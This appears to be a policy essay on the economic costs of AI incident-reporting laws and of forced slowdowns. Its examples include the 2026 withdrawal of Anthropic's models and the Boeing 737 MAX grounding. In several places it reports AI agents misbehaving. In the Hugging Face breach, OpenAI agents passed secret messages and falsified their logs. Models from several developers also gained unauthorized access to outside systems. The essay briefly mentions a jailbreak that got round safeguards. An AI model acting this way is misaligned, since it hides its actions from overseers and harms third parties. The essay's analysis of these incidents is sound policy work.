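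Bard's error harmed nobody, and outsiders found it in public material, so Google had nothing to report. Investors were worried about competition because Microsoft had presented an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before, and the error made Google appear to be falling behind in its most important business. Google also held a launch event on the day the shares fell that disappointed some observers, so the error may not account for the whole loss.

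Bard's mistake made Google's technology look weak, whereas the incidents of 2026 made OpenAI's and Anthropic's models look powerful but badly controlled. Customers may punish a weak product faster than an unsafe one, which would fit Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic's growth slowed because of the quality of its models. But an AI agent that damages a paying customer's own systems would be both unsafe and a bad product. None of the three disclosures in 2026 was mainly about such harm, so an incident of that kind could hurt a developer more than those did.

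## What a forced slowdown costs a company

A forced slowdown can cost a large AI developer hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks, and a long one could cost billions. The only direct evidence is the withdrawal order of June 2026, which kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. Estimating the loss means guessing how much business moved to Anthropic's other models, but even a low estimate is far more than a year of incident reporting costs.

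### The withdrawal order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. That Friday, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive, effective immediately, that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone.

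According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their technique made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. Early press accounts differed on who had found the technique. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had.

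Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It said applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to issue such orders, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law and said this order did not follow one. Two days before the statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

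The directive gave no details of the security concern, so David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defense of the directive. He said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem and that it was "easily resolved", according to *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) by FutureSearch, a forecasting company. FutureSearch also cites a Semafor report of suspicions that Chinese developers were using the models' outputs to train their own models.

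Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, so Sacks was right that the company could fix it. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those tests are right, the order removed very little danger. Anthropic also says government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extraordinarily strong.

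The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What customers and Anthropic lost

Cybersecurity teams complained most. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders and that no real risk justified it. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said it shortened the time companies had to strengthen their systems before attackers made full use of AI.

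Most other customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, such as Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. The timing also limited the immediate loss. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions at no extra cost until June 22 and charge for it afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, so subscribers would have paid nothing extra for ten of the 18 lost days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in most subscriptions until July 7, for up to half of a customer's weekly limit, so the extra charges began about two weeks late.

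Lost sales are only part of the cost. The new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, which makes the product slightly worse. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, teams dedicated to joint research and a significant amount of computing power. It had already been cooperating with government testers, so it might have made some of these promises without the order.

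Anthropic's public warnings about its technology may also have contributed to the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Others quoted in the article saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If Girnus is right, warning the public about a model can do a developer much more harm than bad publicity.

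### What the order did to forecasts of Anthropic's value

FutureSearch forecast Anthropic's stock market listing before the order, on June 18 while it was in force, and on July 1 after it ended. These are one forecaster's estimates.

| Forecast | Before the order | During the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median market value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
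| Low end of the range for that value | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Median listing date | December 20, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late end of the range for that date | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |

The ranges are meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The order barely changed the most likely outcome but made the bad outcomes worse. After it ended, the low-end valuation regained about three-quarters of what it had lost. FutureSearch attributes the small rise in the median to SpaceX's successful listing.

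FutureSearch also left its forecast of Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 unchanged. It expected the damage to come mainly from having to tell investors that the government could switch off the company's best product at short notice. Anthropic did later tell them this, and that source of damage remained after the models came back. The company warned that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" however they ended, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

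The forecasts are too imprecise to measure the order's effect closely. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that by late October, people expected Anthropic to list at $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion. FutureSearch's original range ended at $1.6 trillion, so the forecast was probably wrong by much more than the order could have changed it. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about a month earlier than FutureSearch had expected even before the order.

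Traders reacted more strongly than FutureSearch did. A contract that tracked Anthropic's pre-IPO value fell 3.7% after the order, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7%*. That would be a loss of about $36 billion at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's most recent funding round, far more than 18 days of sales could be worth. Traders may have feared a longer ban or repeated ones. But outstanding bets on the contract came to only about $8.6 million, so a few people could have moved the price.

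### A formula for the cost of a halt

The earlier formula for a slowdown becomes more useful if it separates lost sales from idle resources:

- cost = T × R × (1 − m) + F + L

T is still the number of days. R is the daily revenue the affected models would have brought in, and m is the share of that revenue that moves to the company's other models. F is the cost of idle staff and equipment, and L is the value of customers who leave for good.

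F should cover only resources that were not serving the lost sales, mainly the computers used to develop future models. If a company can't sell a model, the computers that would have run it stand idle, but the lost revenue already includes the money that would have paid for them, so including them in F would count that money twice. The cost of the development computers is a rough estimate of the value of the research the company could not do.

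Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three days when the order came, so their share of revenue has to be assumed. Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, so a customer who paid by use and sent the same work to Opus would have paid half as much. That makes 50% a reasonable middle value for m.

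| Case | Revenue from the two models | Share moved to other models | Revenue lost in 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% of the total | 50% | $57 million |
| Middle | 20% | 50% | $229 million |
| High | 40% | None | $918 million |

The low case may be the most accurate because the models were new and many subscribers were not yet paying extra for them. A ban on a model that customers had used for months would be closer to the middle or high case. Even the high case is only about 8% of a quarter's revenue.

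A slowdown that cut Anthropic's revenue would also cut its profit by nearly as much. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Even if Anthropic saved the full cost of running its models for the sales it lost, each lost dollar of revenue would still reduce its profit by about 85 cents.

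F was probably small in June because the order did not stop research, although foreign employees lost access to the company's best models. L could have been larger. If customers who provided 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue had left for good, the company would have lost $232 million in sales over the next year at the second-quarter rate, about as much as the entire loss of sales in the middle case. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn notes that many contracts let them cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. But third-quarter revenue rules out a mass departure.

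In the earlier example, a year of incident reporting cost a much smaller company $1.6 million. In the middle case, Anthropic lost that much about every three hours of the ban. Even if its own reporting cost ten times as much, Anthropic would have lost the same amount in a little more than one day of the ban. Reporting is more expensive when it leads to lost trust. A report that cost a company $50 million in lost customers and settlements would be as expensive as about four days of the ban.

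### What changes in a six-month pause

The June order removed finished models from sale but let development continue. A pause would stop development while finished models stayed on sale, so the first term of the formula would start at zero and most of the early cost would come from F.

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. If a six-month pause had covered the same period and Anthropic had found other uses for half of that capacity, such as serving customers or doing safety research, the other half would have cost $4.9 billion and produced nothing. That is about five times the $974 million operating profit that Rijo reports for the second quarter.

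A later pause would cost more because Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing power than it uses now. Mowshowitz put its commitments at roughly $800 billion in late October, and the amended filing a few days later raised the figure to $895.4 billion. The payments are spread over many years on different schedules, so the cost of a six-month pause depends on when they are due.

| Assumption | Computing bill for six months | Cost if half stands idle |
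|---|---|---|
| Research spending of early 2026 | $9.7 billion | $4.9 billion |
| $895.4 billion spread evenly over ten years | $44.8 billion | $22.4 billion |
| $895.4 billion spread evenly over five years | $89.5 billion | $44.8 billion |

Using $800 billion instead would reduce the last two rows by about a tenth. The commitments also include computers that will serve customers, and these would keep running during a pause on training, so the idle share could be well below half.

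Anthropic could escape some of these payments. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and found that $441 billion (70%) was non-cancellable. Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-month pause, it would pay for about three months and save about $3.75 billion. It might struggle to get the computers back when the pause ended.

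Anthropic could probably cover the cost of a forced pause. Tully reports that it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and expected to raise about $100 billion more from its listing. A developer with similar commitments and less cash could run out of money during the same pause.

Another way to measure the cost is to estimate the revenue that new models would have brought in. Suppose Anthropic's revenue would have grown 20% a quarter from the third quarter's $17 billion, but a pause kept it flat for six months. The company would lose $3.4 billion in revenue in the first quarter and $7.5 billion in the second, a total of about $10.9 billion. In practice, sales of existing models would probably keep growing for a while, but some of the loss would come after the pause, when the delayed models would have been on sale. Adding this figure to the cost of idle research computers would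 count the same loss twice, because the research was meant to produce that revenue.

A six-month withdrawal at the same daily rate as the middle case in June would have cost Anthropic about $2.3 billion in sales, not counting any customers who left for good. The daily rate would probably change, though, since customers would have more time to move to a rival.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

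Aviation offers a real example of a long withdrawal. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. It let the aircraft fly again on November 18, 2020, about 20 months later. In January 2020, when Boeing expected the grounding to last until the middle of that year, the company estimated that it would cost about $18.6 billion:

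- $8.3 billion in compensation and other concessions to customers;
- $6.3 billion in higher costs of building the aircraft;
- $4 billion in abnormal production costs during 2020, when the factory stopped and slowly restarted.

Boeing's January 2020 estimate of the cost of the 737 MAX grounding came to about 18% of its revenue in 2018, the last full year before the grounding. The estimate excluded profit on aircraft that Boeing failed to sell. Its airliner deliveries fell from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and it made its first annual loss in more than 20 years. The January estimate is more useful than later ones because the pandemic soon cut demand for all aircraft.

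If a six-month withdrawal cost Anthropic the same share of revenue per month, the total would be about $3.4 billion at its second-quarter rate of sales. That is the same order of magnitude as the formula's $2.3 billion, which slightly supports the estimate, but the two businesses differ in ways that could make Anthropic's cost higher or lower.

Boeing's customers could not easily leave because its main rival, Airbus, had orders for years of production. An airline that canceled might have waited a long time for a replacement. Boeing therefore kept many customers but had to compensate them. AI customers can often switch developers much faster, so a developer might pay less compensation and lose more business. But Anthropic could offer most of its customers another model immediately, while an airline could not replace a grounded fleet quickly.

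Some of the $18.6 billion is due to the crashes and the design fault behind them rather than the grounding, since passengers and airlines might have avoided the aircraft anyway. The grounding was long partly because Boeing had to fix the aircraft and satisfy regulators in several countries. Anthropic's new filter took less than three weeks, but a fault in how a model pursues its goals could take much longer to fix.

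### Halting one company or all of them

In June, Anthropic's rivals kept operating, so a customer who needed Fable 5 could try OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same day and had a reason to stay with it if it worked well. When a government halts only one developer, the loss of customers to rivals (L) can therefore become the largest part of the cost, and it grows as customers rebuild their software around a rival's model.

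If every developer had to stop training, customers would have no better model to switch to. Each company would keep selling its existing models and would probably keep most of its customers, so L would be much smaller. It would receive future revenue later but would not lose that revenue to a rival.

An industry-wide pause would protect a developer's market share, but its idle computers could be a bigger problem than if it paused alone. If only Anthropic had to stop training, it could try to rent its spare computers to developers that were still working. If everyone stopped, they would all have spare computers at the same time and few outside buyers. They could use some of the computers to serve more customers, perhaps at lower prices, but whoever had promised to pay for the rest would bear the cost.

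### The case for slowing down together

Supporters of coordinated pacing think this protection makes a slowdown affordable. In June, Anthropic argued that everyone would benefit if AI developers were able to slow down or stop for a while, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AI company staff argued for coordinated pacing in a public statement in July, and Amodei took up the idea in September.

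*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so capabilities could improve faster than people can understand and control them. The second is the Hugging Face breach, which alarmed Amodei. He worries that within six to twelve months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right about the danger, the cost of a slowdown should be weighed against that damage.

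Amodei thinks earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models can, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
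2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei describes pacing as taking enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that companies have done so. It does not mean halting training. He believes that if developers did this together, they could do the necessary work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

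In November, Amodei turned these ideas into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It included risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a wider limit on the pace of development. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. The pacing he supports therefore differs from the six-month pause in the calculations above. It would leave many research computers in use, so it should cost less per month, but it could last much longer.

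A company that slows down alone risks losing its customers, but if its competitors slow down too, it mostly delays its gains. Anthropic's plans follow the same logic. Mowshowitz concluded from its listing documents that it would accept evaluators even if its competitors didn't, but would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

### Why a shared slowdown could still be expensive

Foreign competition is the most obvious problem. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly concludes that a pause would require developers in several countries, including both the United States and China, to stop under the same conditions, with effective checks.

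If American developers are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while foreign rivals continue at full speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. In that time, the Americans make nine months of progress, which gives them nine extra months for safety work. At any reduced speed, the extra time they can gain before losing the lead equals their starting lead. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a lead of a year or two, unless foreign developers also slowed down. They might do so without an agreement if much of their progress comes from copying American models. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports to China, which could help preserve the lead by slowing Chinese developers.

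Antitrust law is a second obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, which could include a promise to delay better products. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The voluntary agreement that five state legislators requested in September could therefore be harder to make than a law that imposes the same limit on everyone. OpenAI said in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

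Even a lawful limit would need enforcement, because cheating could be very profitable. Suppose that obeying a pause costs a developer $5 billion in idle computers, and that secretly breaking it would win $15 billion in business from rivals that obeyed. Cheating is then worth $20 billion. If regulators had a 50% chance of catching the cheat, the fine would have to exceed $40 billion to remove the incentive. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models would be about $1.4 billion for a company with Anthropic's second-quarter rate of revenue.

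Better monitoring would help more than a larger fine. Embedded evaluators might discover forbidden training before the developer could sell the new model, and a government could then keep the model off the market. The developer would gain no customers from it and would have wasted the computing power used to train it. But evaluators would need deep access to a company's research, which could expose its secrets, and they would have to work inside every developer capable of breaking the limit.

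A coordinated slowdown would also leave a developer's existing contracts in place. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. According to Mowshowitz, it also said that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. A speed limit on that kind of improvement would reduce that risk if it bound every developer, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing. The same rule would hurt developers less than Anthropic if they had committed to less or had better rights to cancel.

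Even a uniform limit might not be neutral, because a company that is ahead gains more from keeping everyone in place than one that is catching up. Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor it over competitors. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic too, and its large commitments give it a strong reason to avoid an unnecessary slowdown. But rivals that are behind still have reason to question Amodei's claim that nobody would lose a commercial advantage.

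Investors did not seem to treat Amodei's September call as a serious threat to Anthropic's value. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares, so their reaction can't be measured cleanly. But between the funding round in late May and late October, Anthropic's expected valuation roughly doubled, from $965 billion to between $1.8 trillion and $2.0 trillion. Rapid revenue growth could explain much of that rise and could have hidden a loss caused by the call. Investors may also have thought a binding agreement unlikely, in which case they had little reason to pay less for a company that would not slow down alone.

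## Whether the burden falls only on developers that caused harm

A developer with no incidents still has to pay for most of what a reporting law requires. In 2026, California's large frontier developers had to maintain published safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly required an incident report by the end of November. Almost all the cost of complying that year therefore seems to have been unrelated to harm.

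### The state triggers and the Hugging Face breach

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of another company's data without injuring anyone, none of these three categories would apply, because the damage would be below the $1 billion threshold.

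| Category | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights, causing death or injury | No, because it injured nobody |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No, for the same reason |
| Catastrophic harm | No, because the damage was limited |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research published evidence that the agents had. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Jonathan Snow, of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, had said that the breach "did not meet the threshold"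 at a hearing on August 10, before the investigators published.

Deception alone would not have made the breach reportable, because the breach also had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach arguably involved both. Arnold and Llerena still consider it far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the definition describes. They also object to making a company settle such questions before it has to report, because reports are meant to produce the information needed to answer them.

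The state triggers therefore miss some developers whose models caused harm. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. Fischer and Presta describe two other cases, in which an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. But the deception category can require a report from a developer whose model harmed nobody.

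California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI over the hack, even though the company had stayed below the threshold. The lack of known reports does not prove that no incident qualified. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### Why European coverage is uncertain

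OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. The AI Act requires a report of a "serious incident", which it defines by the resulting harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers disagree about whether the breach meets this definition. Fischer and Presta think it arguably does not. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

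OpenAI did not handle every incident the same way. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The Commission's non-binding guidance and the voluntary Code of Practice both cover cybersecurity breaches, but neither requires every developer to report them. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so two developers whose models caused the same harm could have different reporting duties.

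OpenAI notified the authorities, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### What a developer pays without an incident

The table lists the main recurring duties of a large frontier developer once all three state laws are fully in force in 2028. The California duties come from the statute. The New York duties come from the State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act. The Illinois duties come from two law firms' summaries of the law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

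| Duty without any incident | How often | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months by default | All three states |
| Review the published safety framework | Yearly | All three |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially changed model | At each release | All three |
| File a statement of ownership | Yearly in Illinois, every two years in New York | Illinois and New York |
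| Pay toward the cost of running the law | As the state requires | Illinois and New York |
| Hire an independent auditor | Yearly | Illinois |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff concerns | All year, with monthly updates to the employee | California and Illinois |

On the default schedule, a developer that had caused no harm would send the three states 12 risk summaries a year, as well as an audit report and one or two ownership statements. It would also need people and software to detect incidents, keep logs and decide whether an event had to be reported. Illinois also makes developers keep an unredacted copy of each audit while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

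The standing cost may be much smaller than the table suggests, because only work that developers weren't already doing counts as a cost of the law. In a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's co-sponsors wrote that large developers were already voluntarily doing most of what it required. Senator Wiener's office likewise described SB 53 as putting existing voluntary commitments into law. This argument is strongest for safety frameworks, which leading developers had already published, and weakest for state fees and the Illinois audit.

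### How size determines who pays

Most of these duties apply only to large frontier developers. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish a basic report on each new model, but they are exempt from the regular risk summaries, state fees and audits.

Revenue is a poor guide to which developers cause harm. A developer with $600 million in revenue and no incidents pays every standing cost, while one that trained its model with too little computing power to be covered owes nothing, even if the model contributes to a death. Revenue is a sensible guide to who can afford to comply, though, and the co-sponsors said SB 53 would impose no burden on smaller companies.

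Computing power is also an imperfect guide to risk. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the risk from an AI agent also depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading malicious program. A law limited to frontier models might not require anyone to report such an incident.

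California's thresholds could change, because from 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the law works for years. Covering smaller developers would bring in more companies that might cause harm, but it would also impose ongoing costs on many more that never cause any.

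### What official estimates show about standing costs

The best official figures come from a much larger program. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, known as CIRCIA, requires organizations in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA estimated that:

- the rule would cover 316,244 organizations;
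- they would file 210,525 reports by 2033;
- it would cost them about $1.4 billion, and the government about $1.2 billion.

Even if every report came from a different organization, 105,719 organizations, or a third of the total, would never file. If incidents were spread randomly across organizations, just over half would never file. The true share is probably higher, because attackers hit some organizations repeatedly and one incident can produce several reports.

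CISA expected industry to spend the most on learning what the rule required, more than on preserving records or reporting. Every covered organization would bear that cost. CISA's summary figures do not separate organizations that report from those that never do. As a rough estimate, if learning the rule made up 40% of industry's total costs and every organization spent the same amount on it, those that never reported would bear between 13% and 21% of the total costs.

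These figures are for a proposed rule. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule and moved its target to May 2026, while business groups pressed it to cover fewer organizations. A narrower rule would cost less overall. The estimate covers reporting and record-keeping, but not the monitoring an organization needs to notice an incident.

The official cost estimate in the Senate's analysis of SB 53, a California AI law, covers only state spending. The state's Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight staff and outside consultants. The department assumed it would receive the incident reports, but the final law gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services.

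California planned to pay for this out of its general budget, but New York will charge large frontier developers the cost of running its law. If New York's office also cost $2 million a year and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 whether or not it had an incident. That is twice the $200,000 in staff and lawyers' time assumed earlier for a single report.

### Cheap reports and a fair burden

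The claim that reporting is cheap is hard to reconcile with the claim that its cost falls on developers that caused harm, though supporters of reporting laws often make both. If only one of five equal-sized developers has an incident it must report, all five still pay the standing cost of $1.4 million a year used in the earlier example.

| Policy | Cost to the four harmless developers | Cost to the fifth developer | Share paid by harmless developers |
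|---|---|---|---|
| A slowdown that costs each developer $200 million | $800 million | $200 million | 80% |
| A reporting law, if a report costs $200,000 | $5.6 million | $1.6 million | 78% |
| A reporting law, if a report costs $50 million | $5.6 million | $51.4 million | 10% |

If a report takes only staff and lawyers' time, harmless developers bear almost the same share of the burden as they would under a slowdown. Their share falls sharply only if reporting is expensive, perhaps because it leads to lost customers or lawsuits. More of the burden then falls on developers that caused harm, but this happens because reporting is expensive, which is the reason critics give for opposing the law.

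The harmless developers still pay far less in dollars under a reporting law. In this example they pay $5.6 million in total, less than 1% of what the slowdown costs them. A fairness argument based on that difference is much stronger than one based on shares of the burden, and it does not depend on who had the incident.

When fewer kinds of incident trigger a law, developers that caused no harm bear a larger share of the industry's costs. In a year when no developer has a reportable incident, they bear all of them. A law that covers only rare catastrophes could easily produce many such years, even though it looks closely tied to harm.

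### When somebody else caused the harm

The state laws require a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" one of its models, whether or not the developer was to blame. If a thief steals a model's weights and somebody dies as a result, the developer is one of the victims and still has to report. The developer must also report if a user gets expert help from the model in making a weapon that kills a hundred people.

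The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that was already publicly available in much the same form. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. But a contribution can be material even when it is far from the main cause.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer's product causes harm. The loss-of-control category is not explicitly limited to the developer's control, so it might include a customer's loss of control over a system built on the model. A careful developer could therefore have to report an injury caused mainly by a customer's carelessness. The customer would usually have no duty to report it, because it did not train a frontier model.

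The developer also has to know that the incident happened. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download often can't monitor how its models are used, as it could if it ran them on its own servers. For this reason, Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend across the companies that supply and deploy a model. Under present laws, a developer of open models may file fewer reports than its rivals simply because it sees less of how its models are used.

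Victims may also be unable to tell whose agent attacked them. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents to their developers. Developers would then be less likely to avoid a report just because nobody had identified their model. But tracing an agent to its developer would not establish who was at fault.

### Reporting an incident without admitting fault

A report records that an event happened and involved the developer's model. Fault depends on other facts, such as whether the company took reasonable care or whether somebody else broke the law. The states' reporting forms have no question about who was to blame. Senator Wiener's office said SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, so a developer's liability for an accident still depends on other laws.

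Other reporting systems explicitly separate reporting from fault. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or its maker caused the injury. Congress went further in CIRCIA, barring the use of incident reports as evidence in court and prohibiting lawsuits based solely on the filing of a report.

New York's protection is weaker than CIRCIA's. It lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible, which the developer could probably have done anyway, and it doesn't keep the report out of court. Adding protections like CIRCIA's would make developers less likely to pay for harm someone else caused, but victims would lose evidence they might need.

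Sometimes nobody is clearly at fault under existing law. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer-crime statute requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. This requirement is hard to apply when an AI agent acts without instructions. A reporting duty can still apply, because it only requires someone to describe what happened.

### Losses at developers with no incident

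One company's incident can also reduce sales at companies that did nothing wrong. The clearest evidence comes from toy recalls. In 2007 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products, mostly because of lead. Nearly all the recalled toys came from China. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) examines what American shoppers bought afterwards.

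Manufacturers that had recalled nothing sold about 25% fewer infant and preschool toys that Christmas. Share prices also suggested large losses across the toy industry. But when a manufacturer recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types did not fall unusually far. Parents seem to have avoided the kind of toy they associated with the danger, whoever made it.

The 25% may partly reflect other causes of weak preschool toy sales that season. Even so, the pattern suggests that a developer with a clean record could lose sales if customers came to distrust AI agents in general. The loss could also be mostly in agents, with sales of ordinary chatbots largely unaffected.

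Small losses at developers that were not involved in an incident can add up to a large share of the total loss. Suppose one of five equally sized developers loses $100 million after an incident, and the other four lose $25 million each because customers become nervous. The four uninvolved developers bear half the total loss. If they lost $10 million each, they would bear 29%.

A rival might instead gain AI customers who consider it safer. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether customers think the fault is specific to one company. The 2026 disclosures gave them reason to think it was common, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems.

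Anthropic's warnings to investors include public hostility to AI and a catastrophe too large for insurers to cover. Either could also hurt a developer that had no incident of its own. After such a catastrophe, other developers might struggle to buy insurance.

A reporting law causes only part of any spillover. Customers who learn of an incident from its victim may lose confidence in the industry even if the developer never reports it. Public reporting could increase spillovers by revealing more incidents, or reduce them by showing customers which developers had none.

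Regulation can spread the burden more widely than customers do. OpenAI's leaders responded to the Hugging Face breach by calling for a stronger SB 53, which would also bind their competitors. The White House's response to Anthropic's October incidents applied to every AI company. If an incident at one developer led to an industry-wide slowdown, developers that caused no harm would lose far more than they would by complying with a reporting law.

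### The closer the duty is to harm, the less it warns

A government could make a reporting duty fairer by limiting it to developers whose models had seriously hurt somebody. But as Arnold and Llerena argue, a government will usually hear about mass casualties without a special report. The incidents of 2026 show how much information a government can miss by requiring reports only after serious harm.

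| A law that required reports of | Incidents from 2026 that it would probably have covered |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or catastrophic damage | None of those listed below |
| Unauthorized access to outsiders' systems | The Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's three incidents disclosed in July, and the Gemini and Australian cases |
| Near misses and misuse of outsiders' services as well | All of the above, plus the visa applications and the false police tip |

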